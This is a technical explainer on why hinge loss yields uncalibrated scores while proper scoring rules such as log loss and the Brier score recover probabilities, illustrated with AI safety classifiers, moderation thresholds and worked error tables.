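# Hinge Loss, Proper Scoring Rules and Calibrated Confidence in AI Safety Classifiers

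## Classifier scores and the safety decisions they feed

A binary classifier is a program that sorts inputs into two classes, as a spam filter does. In AI safety, the inputs are usually prompts sent to a language model, its responses, or whole conversations, and the classes are harmful and harmless, according to the operator's written definition of harm. Nearly all such classifiers compute a number for the input, called the score, and a separate rule turns the score into a decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its classifiers have to process trillions of input and output tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that volume, people can review only a small share of the cases.

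Whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm depends first on the training loss, the penalty that the designers chose to minimise when they fitted the classifier to examples. Log loss and the Brier score penalise stated probabilities, and both are lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one. Hinge loss, which is used to train the once very popular support vector machine (SVM), is lowest when the classifier puts each input firmly on its likelier side of a boundary, and nobody can recover the probability from the resulting score.

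### From examples to a score

A classifier is trained on examples that a person or another model has labeled harmful (+1) or harmless (−1). It is a function f with adjustable parameters, and f(x) is its score for an input with features x. The operator treats the input as harmful when f(x) ≥ t, where t is the threshold. Some scores range from 0 to 1. Others can be any real number, and the threshold is then usually zero.

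Most users of a score want the true class probability, η(x), which is the chance that an input with features x belongs to the harmful class. It often lies strictly between 0 and 1 because the features don't fully determine the class. Biology has many such inputs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it is meant to stop. A vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may therefore type the same question. If harm depends on intent, and 3 in 100 of the people who send that exact text mean harm, then η(x) is 0.03, and more training on the text alone won't move it to 0 or 1.

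Many training losses depend on the score only through the margin, which is the label (+1 for harmful, −1 for not harmful) times the score. An input with score 2 has margin 2 if it is harmful and −2 if it is not. With the threshold at zero, a positive margin means the classifier got the example right, and a larger positive margin means the score was further from the threshold. Hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), is 3 at a margin of −2, 1 at a margin of 0, and 0 at margins of 1 or more. Logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), is about 2.13 at a margin of −2, 0.69 at 0, 0.31 at 1 and 0.05 at 3, and it never reaches zero.

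Logistic loss is a margin-based loss whose scores can be converted to probabilities. It is log loss written in terms of the margin, and the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) converts a score of 2 to a probability of 88%. Hinge loss has a similar curve, but its scores cannot be converted this way, because the best possible score is the same for an input with a 60% chance of harm as for one with a 95% chance. Most safety classifiers in current use are language models fine-tuned for the job, and this fine-tuning ordinarily minimises log loss, so they do not necessarily have the same problem.

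### What the scores decide

A classifier score can send a case to a human reviewer. OpenAI scans activity with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that trained staff then assess each flagged account or conversation in context, because automated systems may pick up a signal without capturing intent or nuance. The staff can ban the account, escalate the case or dismiss it.

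In June 2025 this process flagged an account whose owner later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then examined it. OpenAI banned the account but did not go to the police, because the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The German broadcaster DW reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. The classifier had got the case to human reviewers, which is what a classifier in this position can do. The decision that people later regretted depended on a further threshold, which the reviewers applied by judgement.

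A score can also stop a request before the model answers it. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Claude Fable 5. If a safety classifier flags a request, the system re-routes it to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Under the launch settings, even a request for help reading lab results could trigger one. In August 2026, Anthropic announced a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company uses the term "safety margin" for the very low-risk requests that a classifier still blocks as a precaution. This term is unrelated to the margin in a loss function.

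Developers train a reward model on human or AI preferences to rate responses. A rule called a gate then accepts, rejects or redirects each output depending on whether its score passes a threshold. Suppose a team is collecting answers on which to fine-tune a chatbot. It draws eight answers to a question about the safe dose of a painkiller, and the reward model rates them from −0.4 to 2.3. The team sets the threshold at 1.5, so it adds the two answers that pass to the training set and discards the other six. These scores are not probabilities, but using the same threshold for every question still assumes that 1.5 always means the same level of quality, much like the assumption people make about a score of 0.8.

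The consequences of a false alarm differ across these settings, and those of a miss differ at least as much. In a review queue, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time. In front of a model, it turns away a legitimate user. At a reward gate, it discards a good answer that the team could perhaps sample again.

### Counting the errors

Take 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and a classifier that flags 288.

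| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 288 | 9,712 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of harmful inputs in the traffic, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 90 of 288, or 31%. Someone could accurately quote either 90% or 31% for this classifier, depending on whether they report recall or precision.

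Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table, so they don't change with the mix of harmful and harmless traffic, provided that the inputs within each class stay the same. Precision is calculated from a column, so it changes with the base rate, which can be far below 1% in real traffic. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with its flagship GPT-5.6 Sol would violate its harassment policy. At that base rate, a classifier with the recall and false-positive rate in the table would flag about 8 real violations and 2,000 harmless turns out of 100,000. Its precision would fall to 0.4%, or roughly one correct flag in 260.

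Published figures rarely cover the whole confusion matrix. OpenAI reported that the system that blocks dangerous content in GPT-5.6 had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity, on an evaluation set it had deliberately made difficult. Recall alone is not enough to judge a classifier, since one that flags everything has a recall of 100%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes classifiers that guard Claude models against jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards). Its final system refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long shadow deployment, a trial in which a system runs on real traffic without affecting users. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false-positive rate was at most about 0.05%, even if every refusal was wrong. That is a strong result for ordinary users, but precision can't be calculated from the refusal rate without knowing how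 many of the refused queries were harmful.

### Ranking, threshold and probability

When people discuss whether a safety classifier is "accurate", they often confuse three properties: its scores rank inputs well, its threshold is in the right place, and its scores are probabilities. A classifier can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A classifier ranks well if harmful inputs tend to score higher than harmless ones, regardless of the scores' size. Cubing every score on a scale from 0 to 1, for example, changes 0.8 to 0.512 but leaves the order of the inputs unchanged. The original and cubed scores therefore rank the inputs equally well, but they cannot both be the probability of harm.

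Where to set the threshold depends on policy and on how harmful each kind of error is, as much as on the classifier. In the Tumbler Ridge case, O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today. The threshold had changed, since the evidence in the account was the same. For the Fable 5 update, the 85% drop in fallbacks does not separate the effect of a looser threshold from that of better ranking, because Anthropic both moved the boundary to let more benign requests through and retrained the classifier to distinguish benign from dual-use queries more finely.

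Calibration makes a score usable as a probability. A classifier is calibrated if, among inputs that score p, a share p turn out to be positive. Of 1,000 inputs that score 0.8, about 800 should be harmful, though chance alone could move the count by about 25 either way. If only 300 are harmful, the score greatly overstates the danger, even if the classifier is good in other respects. However, calibration describes groups of inputs rather than individual ones. If 500 of the 1,000 inputs were certainly harmful and the other 500 each had a 60% chance of being harmful, the score of 0.8 would still be calibrated, even though it would not equal η(x) for any of them.

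Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to each of 100 harmful requests and 0.8 to each of 900 harmless ones. It ranks every harmful request above every harmless one, so a threshold of 0.85 gives 100% recall and a false-positive rate of zero. But the scores are badly wrong as probabilities, because calibration would require 720 of the 900 requests scored 0.8 to be harmful, and none are. A classifier that gives all 1,000 requests a score of 0.1 has the opposite problem. It is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of the requests are harmful, but it is useless for deciding which ones to block.

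A badly calibrated classifier can still make flawless decisions, so calibration hardly matters to a team that blocks everything above one fixed cut-off and has checked that cut-off against labelled examples from its own traffic. It starts to matter when someone uses the score as a probability to estimate how many real cases a review queue will contain, weigh the expected harm of answering against the drawbacks of refusing, combine two classifiers, or apply the same cut-off of 0.8 to harassment and to violence.

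OpenAI's free moderation service returns a yes-or-no flag and, for each category of harm, a score between 0 and 1. In its developer guide, OpenAI describes the score as the model's confidence and shows a frame from a war film that scores above 0.8 for violence. It advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic decisions to block content, and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

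OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports areas under the precision-recall curve ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. To calculate each area, an evaluator records precision and recall at every possible threshold and measures the area under the resulting curve. Only the order of the scores affects the result, so cubing every score would not change it. The figures therefore don't show how often an image with a violence score of 0.8 is in fact violent. *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, a post on a forum for machine-learning students, reproduces what appears to be an earlier version of the guide, which includes the statement that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". The current guide no longer has that statement.

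Anyone can test the calibration of open guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, because the probability they give each label is accessible. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang et al., 2024) tested nine of them on twelve public datasets, comparing each model's confidence in its chosen label with how often that label was correct. On a set of jailbreak prompts, the guard model WildGuard reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 92.8%, yet its confidence differed from its accuracy by 34.9 percentage points on average. Several of the models, including WildGuard, made most of their predictions with between 90% and 100% confidence. If the developers fine-tuned these models in the usual way, with cross-entropy loss, then hinge loss did not cause this miscalibration. Training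 with a loss that favours true probabilities makes it possible to interpret a score as a probability, but does not guarantee that the probability will be accurate on prompts unlike those in the training data.

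## Loss functions that reward true probabilities

Losses that reward true probabilities, known as proper scoring rules, came out of weather forecasting. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, one dry day doesn't prove the forecast wrong, so grading such forecasts requires a rule that works over many days. Brier (1950) pointed out in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that under a poor rule, forecasters may find it easier to work out which forecast will be graded well than to analyse the weather, and then forecast something other than what they believe.

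Brier's remedy was to code the outcome as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, and average the squares. This average is the Brier score, a loss for which lower is better. On ten real forecasts, three for occasions with rain and seven without, he got 0.19, against 0.42 for stating a 30% chance every time. He added the squares for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice those of today's two-class version, which would give 0.095 and 0.21. He wrote that forecasters who stated only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them were "fooling nobody but" themselves.

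Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace log loss to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), which suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and connected it with information theory. They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition, in 1956. Forecasting sites still use both losses to grade people. Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses log loss.

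### The definition and two proofs

Write q for the probability of harm that a classifier states, and η for the true probability. Let ℓ₁(q) be the loss if the input turns out to be harmful and ℓ₀(q) the loss if it turns out to be harmless. The expected loss is then

L(η, q) = η ℓ₁(q) + (1 − η) ℓ₀(q).

The loss is proper if, for every η between 0 and 1, q = η minimizes the expected loss. It is strictly proper if q = η is the only minimizer. Some texts reverse the sign and use rewards instead, which doesn't change the theory. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007), a standard reference on the subject, uses this convention.

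For the Brier score, ℓ₁(q) = (1 − q)² and ℓ₀(q) = q². Multiplying out the expected loss gives η − 2ηq + q², which rearranges to

L(η, q) = (q − η)² + η(1 − η).

The second term doesn't contain q, so the classifier's reported probability can't affect it. The first term is zero when q = η and positive otherwise. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

For log loss, ℓ₁(q) = −log q and ℓ₀(q) = −log(1 − q), with natural logarithms. The slope of the expected loss as q changes is

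−η/q + (1 − η)/(1 − q) = (q − η) / (q(1 − q)).

The denominator is positive for any q strictly between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below η and positive when q is above it. The expected loss therefore has its only minimum at q = η. If η is 0 or 1, the expected loss is −log(1 − q) or −log q, respectively, and is again smallest at q = η.

Absolute error, the gap between q and the outcome, isn't proper. Its expected value is η(1 − q) + (1 − η)q, or η + (1 − 2η)q. This is a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end, and the best q is 1 when η is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. The table gives the expected losses when the true probability is 0.7.

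| Stated probability | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

If the true probability is 0.7, reporting 1 instead of 0.7 lowers the expected absolute error from 0.42 to 0.30. The same change raises the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30 and makes the expected log loss infinite, because the classifier then assigns zero probability to an outcome that occurs 30% of the time.

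In safety traffic, the exaggeration would mostly push scores towards 0. A classifier that minimised absolute error would give a score of 0 to both the vaccine question, which has a 3% chance of harm, and a question with a 40% chance of harm. Hinge loss has the same weakness, since for scores between −1 and 1 it is absolute error on a different scale. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a reward version of this loss, the linear score, for forecasts of continuous quantities. They note its "intuitive appeal" but show that it encourages forecasters to put too much probability on the values they already think most likely.

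The zero-one loss falls between absolute error and the strictly proper losses. It is 1 when the stated probability is on the wrong side of 0.5 and 0 otherwise. At η = 0.7, every q above 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.30, the lowest possible. The loss is proper because stating 0.7 achieves this minimum, but stating 0.51 or 1 does too, so nobody could recover the 0.7 from the output of a classifier trained with this loss.

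### Savage's representation

There are infinitely many strictly proper losses, and the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1971 that a single curve determines each of them. The curve is convex when scores are written as rewards, and it flips to become concave, shaped like an arch, when they are written as losses.

The curve H(η) is the lowest expected loss anyone can achieve at each value of η. For the Brier score it is η(1 − η), an arch that rises from 0 to a peak of 0.25 at η = 0.5 and falls back to 0. If the stated probability stays at 0.7 while the true probability varies, the expected Brier score is the straight line 0.49 − 0.4η. It falls from 0.49 when the input is certainly harmless to 0.09 when it is certainly harmful. The line touches the arch at η = 0.7, where both equal 0.21, and lies above it everywhere else.

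Savage's result is that this picture holds for every proper loss. Each stated probability q has its own straight line, and the loss is proper exactly when H is concave and each line is a tangent to H at the point q. Reid and Williamson (2018), in *Composite Binary Losses*, write the condition for losses as

L(η, q) = H(q) + (η − q) H′(q),

where H′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. The recipe also runs in reverse. Draw any smooth concave curve over the interval from 0 to 1, take the tangent at q, and read off its height at the two ends. The height at η = 0 is the loss for a harmless input and the height at η = 1 is the loss for a harmful one. If the curve has no straight stretches, the resulting loss is strictly proper. Savage himself called his version of the representation "figurative", and Gneiting and Raftery supplied a rigorous one that covers cases such as log loss, where the penalty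 can be infinite.

The gap between the tangent and the curve is the extra expected loss from stating q when the true probability is η. For the Brier score, the gap is (q − η)². For log loss, H is the Shannon entropy, −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η), and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Absolute error fails the test. Its lowest achievable expected loss rises from 0 to a peak of 0.5 at η = 0.5, then falls back to 0. The line for a stated probability of 0.7 is 0.7 − 0.4η, which meets this curve only at the peak. At η = 0.7, where they should touch, the line is 0.12 above the curve.

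### A proper loss as a sum over thresholds

A second way to build the same losses relates more directly to how people use a score. Suppose a team flags an input when q ≥ c, with a penalty of c for a false alarm and 1 − c for a miss. If c is 0.1, the penalty for a miss is nine times the penalty for a false alarm. The expected penalty is (1 − η)c for flagging an input and η(1 − c) for letting it through. Flagging has the lower expected penalty exactly when η > c, so c is the right threshold for those penalties.

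Each threshold therefore comes with its own small loss, which Reid and Williamson write as ℓ_c. It charges for wrong decisions at that threshold and ignores everything else. Every proper loss that charges nothing for a perfect prediction is a weighted sum of these over all thresholds:

ℓ(y, q) = ∫ ℓ_c(y, q) w(c) dc, with c running from 0 to 1.

Here y is the outcome and w(c) is the weight on threshold c, equal to how sharply Savage's curve bends at that point (w = −H″). Gneiting and Raftery attribute a version of this result to Mark Schervish (1989). The Brier score has a weight of 2 at every threshold. If a classifier gives 0.7 to a harmless input, the input is a false alarm only at thresholds up to 0.7. Integrating 2c from 0 to 0.7 gives 0.49, which is 0.7², the Brier score for that input.

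The zero-one loss puts all its weight on the threshold 0.5, so it gives predictions of 0.51 and 1 the same score, because both lead to the same decision at that threshold. A loss is strictly proper when it puts positive weight on every interval of thresholds, however short, because any misstated probability then leads to a wrong decision at thresholds that carry weight.

A classifier often has to work with more than one threshold. The same classifier may send content to a review queue at a low threshold and block it at a high one. Developers who use OpenAI's moderation service set their own cut-offs, which OpenAI can't know when it trains the model. Policies also change after training, as OpenAI's criteria for referring accounts to the police did. A classifier that has learned only whether each input's true probability, η, is above or below 0.5 is of little help to a team that later decides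 to send everything above 5% to a reviewer. A classifier that estimates η closely can be used at either threshold, because η is the right number to compare with any threshold.

The argument is weaker for a team that has chosen a single threshold and plans to keep it. Such a team might prefer a loss with most of its weight near that threshold, and Reid and Williamson regard the freedom to tailor a loss to the problem as a reason to study the weights. If the threshold later moves, however, the loss will emphasize the wrong range of probabilities.

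### Splitting the Brier score

A single average doesn't reveal whether a classifier has done badly because its probabilities are off or because it can't tell harmful inputs from harmless ones. The expected Brier score splits into parts that separate the two. Group the inputs by the probability stated, q, and let r be the share of each group that is harmful. Let π be the base rate. Then

Brier score = average of (q − r)² − average of (r − π)² + π(1 − π).

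The first term measures miscalibration and is zero if each group's share matches its stated probability. The second, resolution, measures how far the groups differ from the overall mix, and it counts in the classifier's favour. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the traffic. Waghmare and Ziegel give the same split for proper losses in general, with other distance measures in place of the squares.

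Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. It scores 100 requests at 0.8, of which 55 are harmful, and the other 900 at 0.1, of which 45 are harmful.

| Group | Requests | Stated, q | Harmful share, r | (q − r)² | (r − π)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.0625 | 0.2025 |
| Low | 900 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Average over all requests | | | | 0.0085 | 0.0225 |

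The uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the Brier score is 0.0085 − 0.0225 + 0.09 = 0.076. The classifier overstates the danger in both groups. Replacing 0.8 with 0.55 and 0.1 with 0.05 would remove the miscalibration and lower the Brier score to 0.0675, but the classifier would be no better at telling requests apart.

The classifier that gives every request 0.1 is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it has no resolution. Its Brier score is the full 0.09, worse than that of the classifier that exaggerates. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are, and added that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 and 1. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, he found that the stated chances were related to how often it rained but not equal to it, and he advised the forecaster to adjust his scale.

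No classifier can eliminate all of the 0.09. Even one that output η(x) for every input would have a Brier score equal to the average of η(1 − η). For the vaccine question, η(1 − η) is 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. A classifier can eliminate the part of the 0.09 that exceeds the average of η(1 − η) through resolution, if the features contain the necessary information.

Brier scores measured on different traffic are hard to compare because the uncertainty term depends on the base rate. At the rate of harassment that OpenAI forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, a program that always states the base rate and never looks at the conversation has a Brier score of 0.000086, which looks excellent. Meteorologists therefore report a skill score, the fraction by which a forecast improves on always forecasting the base rate. In the earlier example, it is 1 − 0.076/0.09, or about 16%. Gneiting and Raftery caution that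 skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying loss is proper, but for the Brier score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible on a large test set.

### Confident errors about rare events

The Brier score and log loss are both minimized in expectation when a classifier reports the true probability, but they penalize errors differently, especially at the low probabilities where safety classifiers mostly operate. If a classifier gives a harmful request a probability of 0.01, the Brier score is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At a probability of 0.0001, they are 0.9998 and 9.2. The Brier score barely changes, while log loss doubles and keeps growing without limit as the stated probability approaches zero.

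This is because the two losses weight decision thresholds differently. At a threshold c, log loss has weight 1/(c(1 − c)), which is 4 at 0.5 and about 101 at 0.01, while the Brier score has the same weight at every threshold. A team that acts on a 1% chance of catastrophe is therefore using a threshold that log loss weights heavily.

Log loss, unlike the Brier score, also depends on the direction of an error. If the true chance of harm is 1%, estimates of 0.01% and 1.99% are equally far off, and each adds about 0.0001 to the expected Brier score. Under log loss, the underestimate adds 0.036 and the overestimate 0.003. *scoring rules*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes log loss as harder on overconfidence than on underconfidence, and suggests that forecasters graded by it may be tempted to err towards caution. Doing so would not improve their expected score, because reporting the true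 probability still minimizes expected log loss.

These differences can change which of two classifiers scores better. For example, a test set might contain 10,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. Classifier A assigns a 0.9 probability of harm to 60 of the harmful requests and a probability of one in ten million to all the others, including the remaining 40 harmful ones. Classifier B assigns 0.01 to every request.

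| | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.0041 | 0.065 |
| Classifier B | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

A has a much better Brier score than B, and it is also the better choice for a team that blocks everything above 0.5, because it catches 60 harmful requests without a false alarm and B catches none. Log loss ranks B higher, which is reasonable if anyone means to use the low scores as probabilities. A gives each of the 9,940 requests it lets through a one in ten million chance of being harmful, which implies about 0.001 missed cases, when there are 40. Replacing that probability with 0.004, the actual share of harmful requests among those let through, would bring A's log loss down to 0.027, well below B's.

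Waghmare and Ziegel observe that proper losses can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and that this is unavoidable. The choice of loss must therefore depend on how the scores will be used. Log loss suits a classifier whose small scores will be used to estimate risk, but it is more sensitive to bad labels than squared error is. If an annotator mistakenly marks a harmless request as harmful and the classifier rightly scores it at 0.0001, that request adds 9.2 to the total log loss but only 1 to the total squared error.

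The choice of loss can also affect training, for a similar reason. The proofs above let q take any value for each input separately, but a real classifier can represent only some functions and learns from a limited number of examples. Mey and Loog (2020), in *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation*, show that minimising a strictly proper loss can recover the true probabilities as the data grow, provided the classifier can represent them and some other conditions hold. If it can't represent them, it ends up at the closest approximation available, and each loss measures closeness differently, by the gap in Savage's picture. Under either log loss or the Brier score, a model too simple to tell two kinds of request apart will give both the average of their true probabilities. If it can tell them apart but can't fit both correctly, minimising log loss will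 generally make it less accurate in the middle of the scale to avoid giving a tiny probability to something that does happen. Minimising the Brier score has this effect less strongly.

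## Why hinge loss does not produce probabilities

Hinge loss applies to a raw score v, which can be any real number, rather than to a stated probability. We can still use the test from the previous section by finding the score with the lowest expected loss for each true probability of harm, η. We could recover η from this score if each η had its own best score, but under hinge loss nearly every η has one of the same two best scores.

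### The best score is +1 or −1

The input is harmful with probability η, and the loss is then max(0, 1 − v). It is harmless with probability 1 − η, and the loss is then max(0, 1 + v). For scores between −1 and 1, the expected loss is

η(1 − v) + (1 − η)(1 + v) = 1 + v(1 − 2η).

This is a straight line in v, so its lowest point is at one end. The line slopes down when η is above 0.5, so the best score in this range is 1, and it slopes up when η is below 0.5, so the best score is −1. Scores outside this range do no better. Above 1, the expected loss is (1 − η)(1 + v), which grows with v, and below −1 it is η(1 − v), which grows as v falls.

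| True probability, η | Loss at v = −2 | v = −1 | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.06 | **0.04** | 1 | 1.96 | 2.94 |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | **0.80** | 1 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| 0.51 | 1.53 | 1.02 | 1 | **0.98** | 1.47 |
| 0.99 | 2.97 | 1.98 | 1 | **0.02** | 0.03 |

When expected hinge loss is minimized, inputs with a 51% chance of harm get a score of 1, the same as inputs with a 99% chance. Inputs with a 2% or 40% chance all get −1. The expected penalty for a negative score is much larger at 99% than at 51%, but the best score is 1 in both cases.

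The exceptions are η = 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0.5, every score from −1 to 1 minimizes the expected loss. If the input is certainly harmful, every score of 1 or more has zero loss, and if it is certainly harmless, every score of −1 or less does.

Rescaling the score shows why hinge loss rewards exaggeration. Let p = (v + 1)/2, so that scores from −1 to 1 become numbers from 0 to 1. Since 1 − v = 2(1 − p) and 1 + v = 2p, hinge loss is 2(1 − p) for a harmful input and 2p for a harmless one, which is exactly twice the absolute error of p. A classifier minimises its expected loss by exaggerating its confidence, so p is not a reliable estimate of the probability that an input is harmful.

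### Link functions

A link function ψ maps probabilities to scores, and its inverse maps scores back to probabilities. The right link for a loss maps each probability η to the score with the lowest expected loss.

For a smooth margin-based loss, a short calculation gives the inverse. Write the loss as φ(m), where m is the margin, and its slope as φ′(m). The expected loss is ηφ(v) + (1 − η)φ(−v). Setting its slope in v to zero gives ηφ′(v) = (1 − η)φ′(−v), and solving for η gives

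η = φ′(−v) / (φ′(v) + φ′(−v)).

Reid and Williamson prove that this is the only consistent way to turn the scores from such a loss into probabilities, apart from some ambiguity where the loss is flat. For logistic loss, the slope is −1/(1 + e^m). The two slopes in the denominator add to −1, so the formula reduces to 1/(1 + e^(−v)), the conversion given at the start for logistic scores.

The table gives the results for five margin-based losses. Mey and Loog work out all of them except the result for exponential loss, which the boosting algorithm AdaBoost minimizes. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (Kotłowski and Dembczyński, 2018) gives the link for exponential loss.

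| Loss | Formula | Best score for η | Probability for score v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−m)) | log(η/(1 − η)) | 1/(1 + e^(−v)) |
| Exponential | e^(−m) | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 1/(1 + e^(−2v)) |
| Squared | (1 − m)² | 2η − 1 | (v + 1)/2 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, 1 − m)² | 2η − 1 | (v + 1)/2, cut off at 0 and 1 |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − m) | 1 if η > 0.5, −1 if η < 0.5 | none |

All five losses depend on the score only through the margin, and four of them allow the probability to be recovered, so depending only on the margin does not prevent recovery.

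The table also shows why the user of a score needs to know the exact loss. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 62% under logistic loss, 73% under exponential loss and 75% under squared loss. The scaling of the margin matters too. *Coherence Functions with Applications in Large-Margin Classification Methods* (Zhang, Dai and Jordan, 2012) defines exponential loss with half the margin, e^(−m/2), and the logistic formula gives the correct probabilities for that version.

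Hinge loss has a slope of −1 for margins below 1 and 0 for margins above 1. With these slopes, the formula gives a probability of 0.5 for every score between −1 and 1, 1 for every higher score, and 0 for every lower one. All other probabilities could only correspond to scores of exactly v = 1 or v = −1, where the slope jumps and the formula has no value.

### What the kink does

The slope jumps at the kink where the sloping part of hinge loss meets the flat part. Suppose 100 requests have identical features and a score of 1, and 70 of them are harmful. Raising the score slightly increases the loss on the 30 harmless requests and leaves it at zero on the 70 harmful ones. Lowering the score slightly reduces the loss on each of the 30 but increases it by the same amount on each of the 70. The score therefore stays at 1. It also stays at 1 if 99 of the requests are harmful and one is harmless.

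Under squared hinge loss, the pull of each example on the score depends on how far its margin is below 1. At a score of 0.4, each harmful request pulls the score up by 1.2 and each harmless one pulls it down by 2.8. With 70 harmful requests and 30 harmless ones, these pulls balance (70 × 1.2 = 30 × 2.8 = 84), so the score settles at 0.4. With 99 harmful requests and 1 harmless one, it settles at 0.98. Because the pulls change gradually with the score, the proportion of harmful requests can be calculated from where the score settles.

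Squared hinge loss is also flat for margins above 1, so a flat part alone does not stop a loss from producing probabilities, and it can even help. Mey and Loog give an example with a single feature x that takes the values −1, 0 and 3, where the true probabilities are 0, 1/3 and 1, and the score must be a straight-line function of x. The line 2x − 1/3 gives scores of about −2.3, −0.3 and 5.7, which convert to exactly the true probabilities after being cut off at 0 and 1. This line minimises squared hinge loss, because a score of 5.7 for an input that is certainly positive adds no loss. Ordinary squared loss penalises the 5.7 for overshooting 1, so its best line is much flatter and gives probabilities of about 4%, 28% and 100%.

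Rounding off the kink in hinge loss makes it invertible, at least in theory. Zhang and colleagues replace hinge loss with the smooth function ρ log(1 + e^((1 − m)/ρ)), where the "temperature" ρ controls the rounding. As ρ approaches zero, the function approaches hinge loss.

| Temperature, ρ | Best score for η = 0.51 | Best score for η = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 5.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 1.46 |
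| 0.01 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| 0 (hinge loss) | 1 | 1 |

At a temperature of 0.01, the probability can still be recovered in theory, but an error of 0.08 in the score is enough to turn an estimate of 50% into near certainty. A loss very close to hinge loss can therefore be a poor source of probabilities even when it meets the mathematical condition for recovering them.

### Strictly proper, weakly proper or neither

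No link function makes hinge loss strictly proper. Mey and Loog show that a strictly proper loss needs a link that gives each probability a score that is best for that probability and no other. Under hinge loss, a score of 1 is best for every probability above 0.5.

Whether hinge loss counts as proper in the weaker sense depends on whether the definition allows a link that isn't invertible. If it does, hinge loss qualifies with a link that sends every probability above 0.5 to a score of 1 and every probability below it to −1. At those two scores, hinge loss is 0 for a correct label and 2 for an incorrect one, so the result is twice the zero-one loss, which is proper but not strictly proper.

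Any loss is proper in this weak sense if the link sends every probability to the same score, because all reports then have equal loss. Mey and Loog add a condition to exclude such cases. Kotłowski and Dembczyński require the link to be strictly increasing, and under their definition hinge loss is not a proper loss with a link. The disagreement is over terminology, because under both definitions the probability cannot be recovered from the score.

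Hinge loss finds the likelier class, as its designers intended. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Comment*, quote a bound showing that a classifier's error rate exceeds the lowest possible error rate by no more than its expected hinge loss exceeds the lowest possible expected hinge loss. This is a strong guarantee for a team that wants to label each input with its likelier class and considers false alarms and misses equally bad. But it applies only at a threshold of 0.5, whereas a strictly proper loss works for every threshold.

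### What more data does to an SVM

The derivation so far treats each input separately and assumes that the classifier can give it any score. An SVM minimises the average hinge loss over its training examples plus a penalty on complicated functions. In its general form, an SVM scores a new input by adding a constant to a weighted sum of the input's similarities to the training examples. A kernel function measures these similarities.

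*Comment* was a reply to a review article by Moguerza and Muñoz, which had listed estimating class probabilities with SVMs as an important open problem. Bartlett and colleagues answered that the problem was not open, because the best score is the sign of 2η − 1 and the SVM's scores converge to it as the training set grows. They wrote that, in the limit, "there is no information about the a posteriori class probabilities" in the outputs. Strictly speaking, the outputs still show whether η is above or below 0.5.

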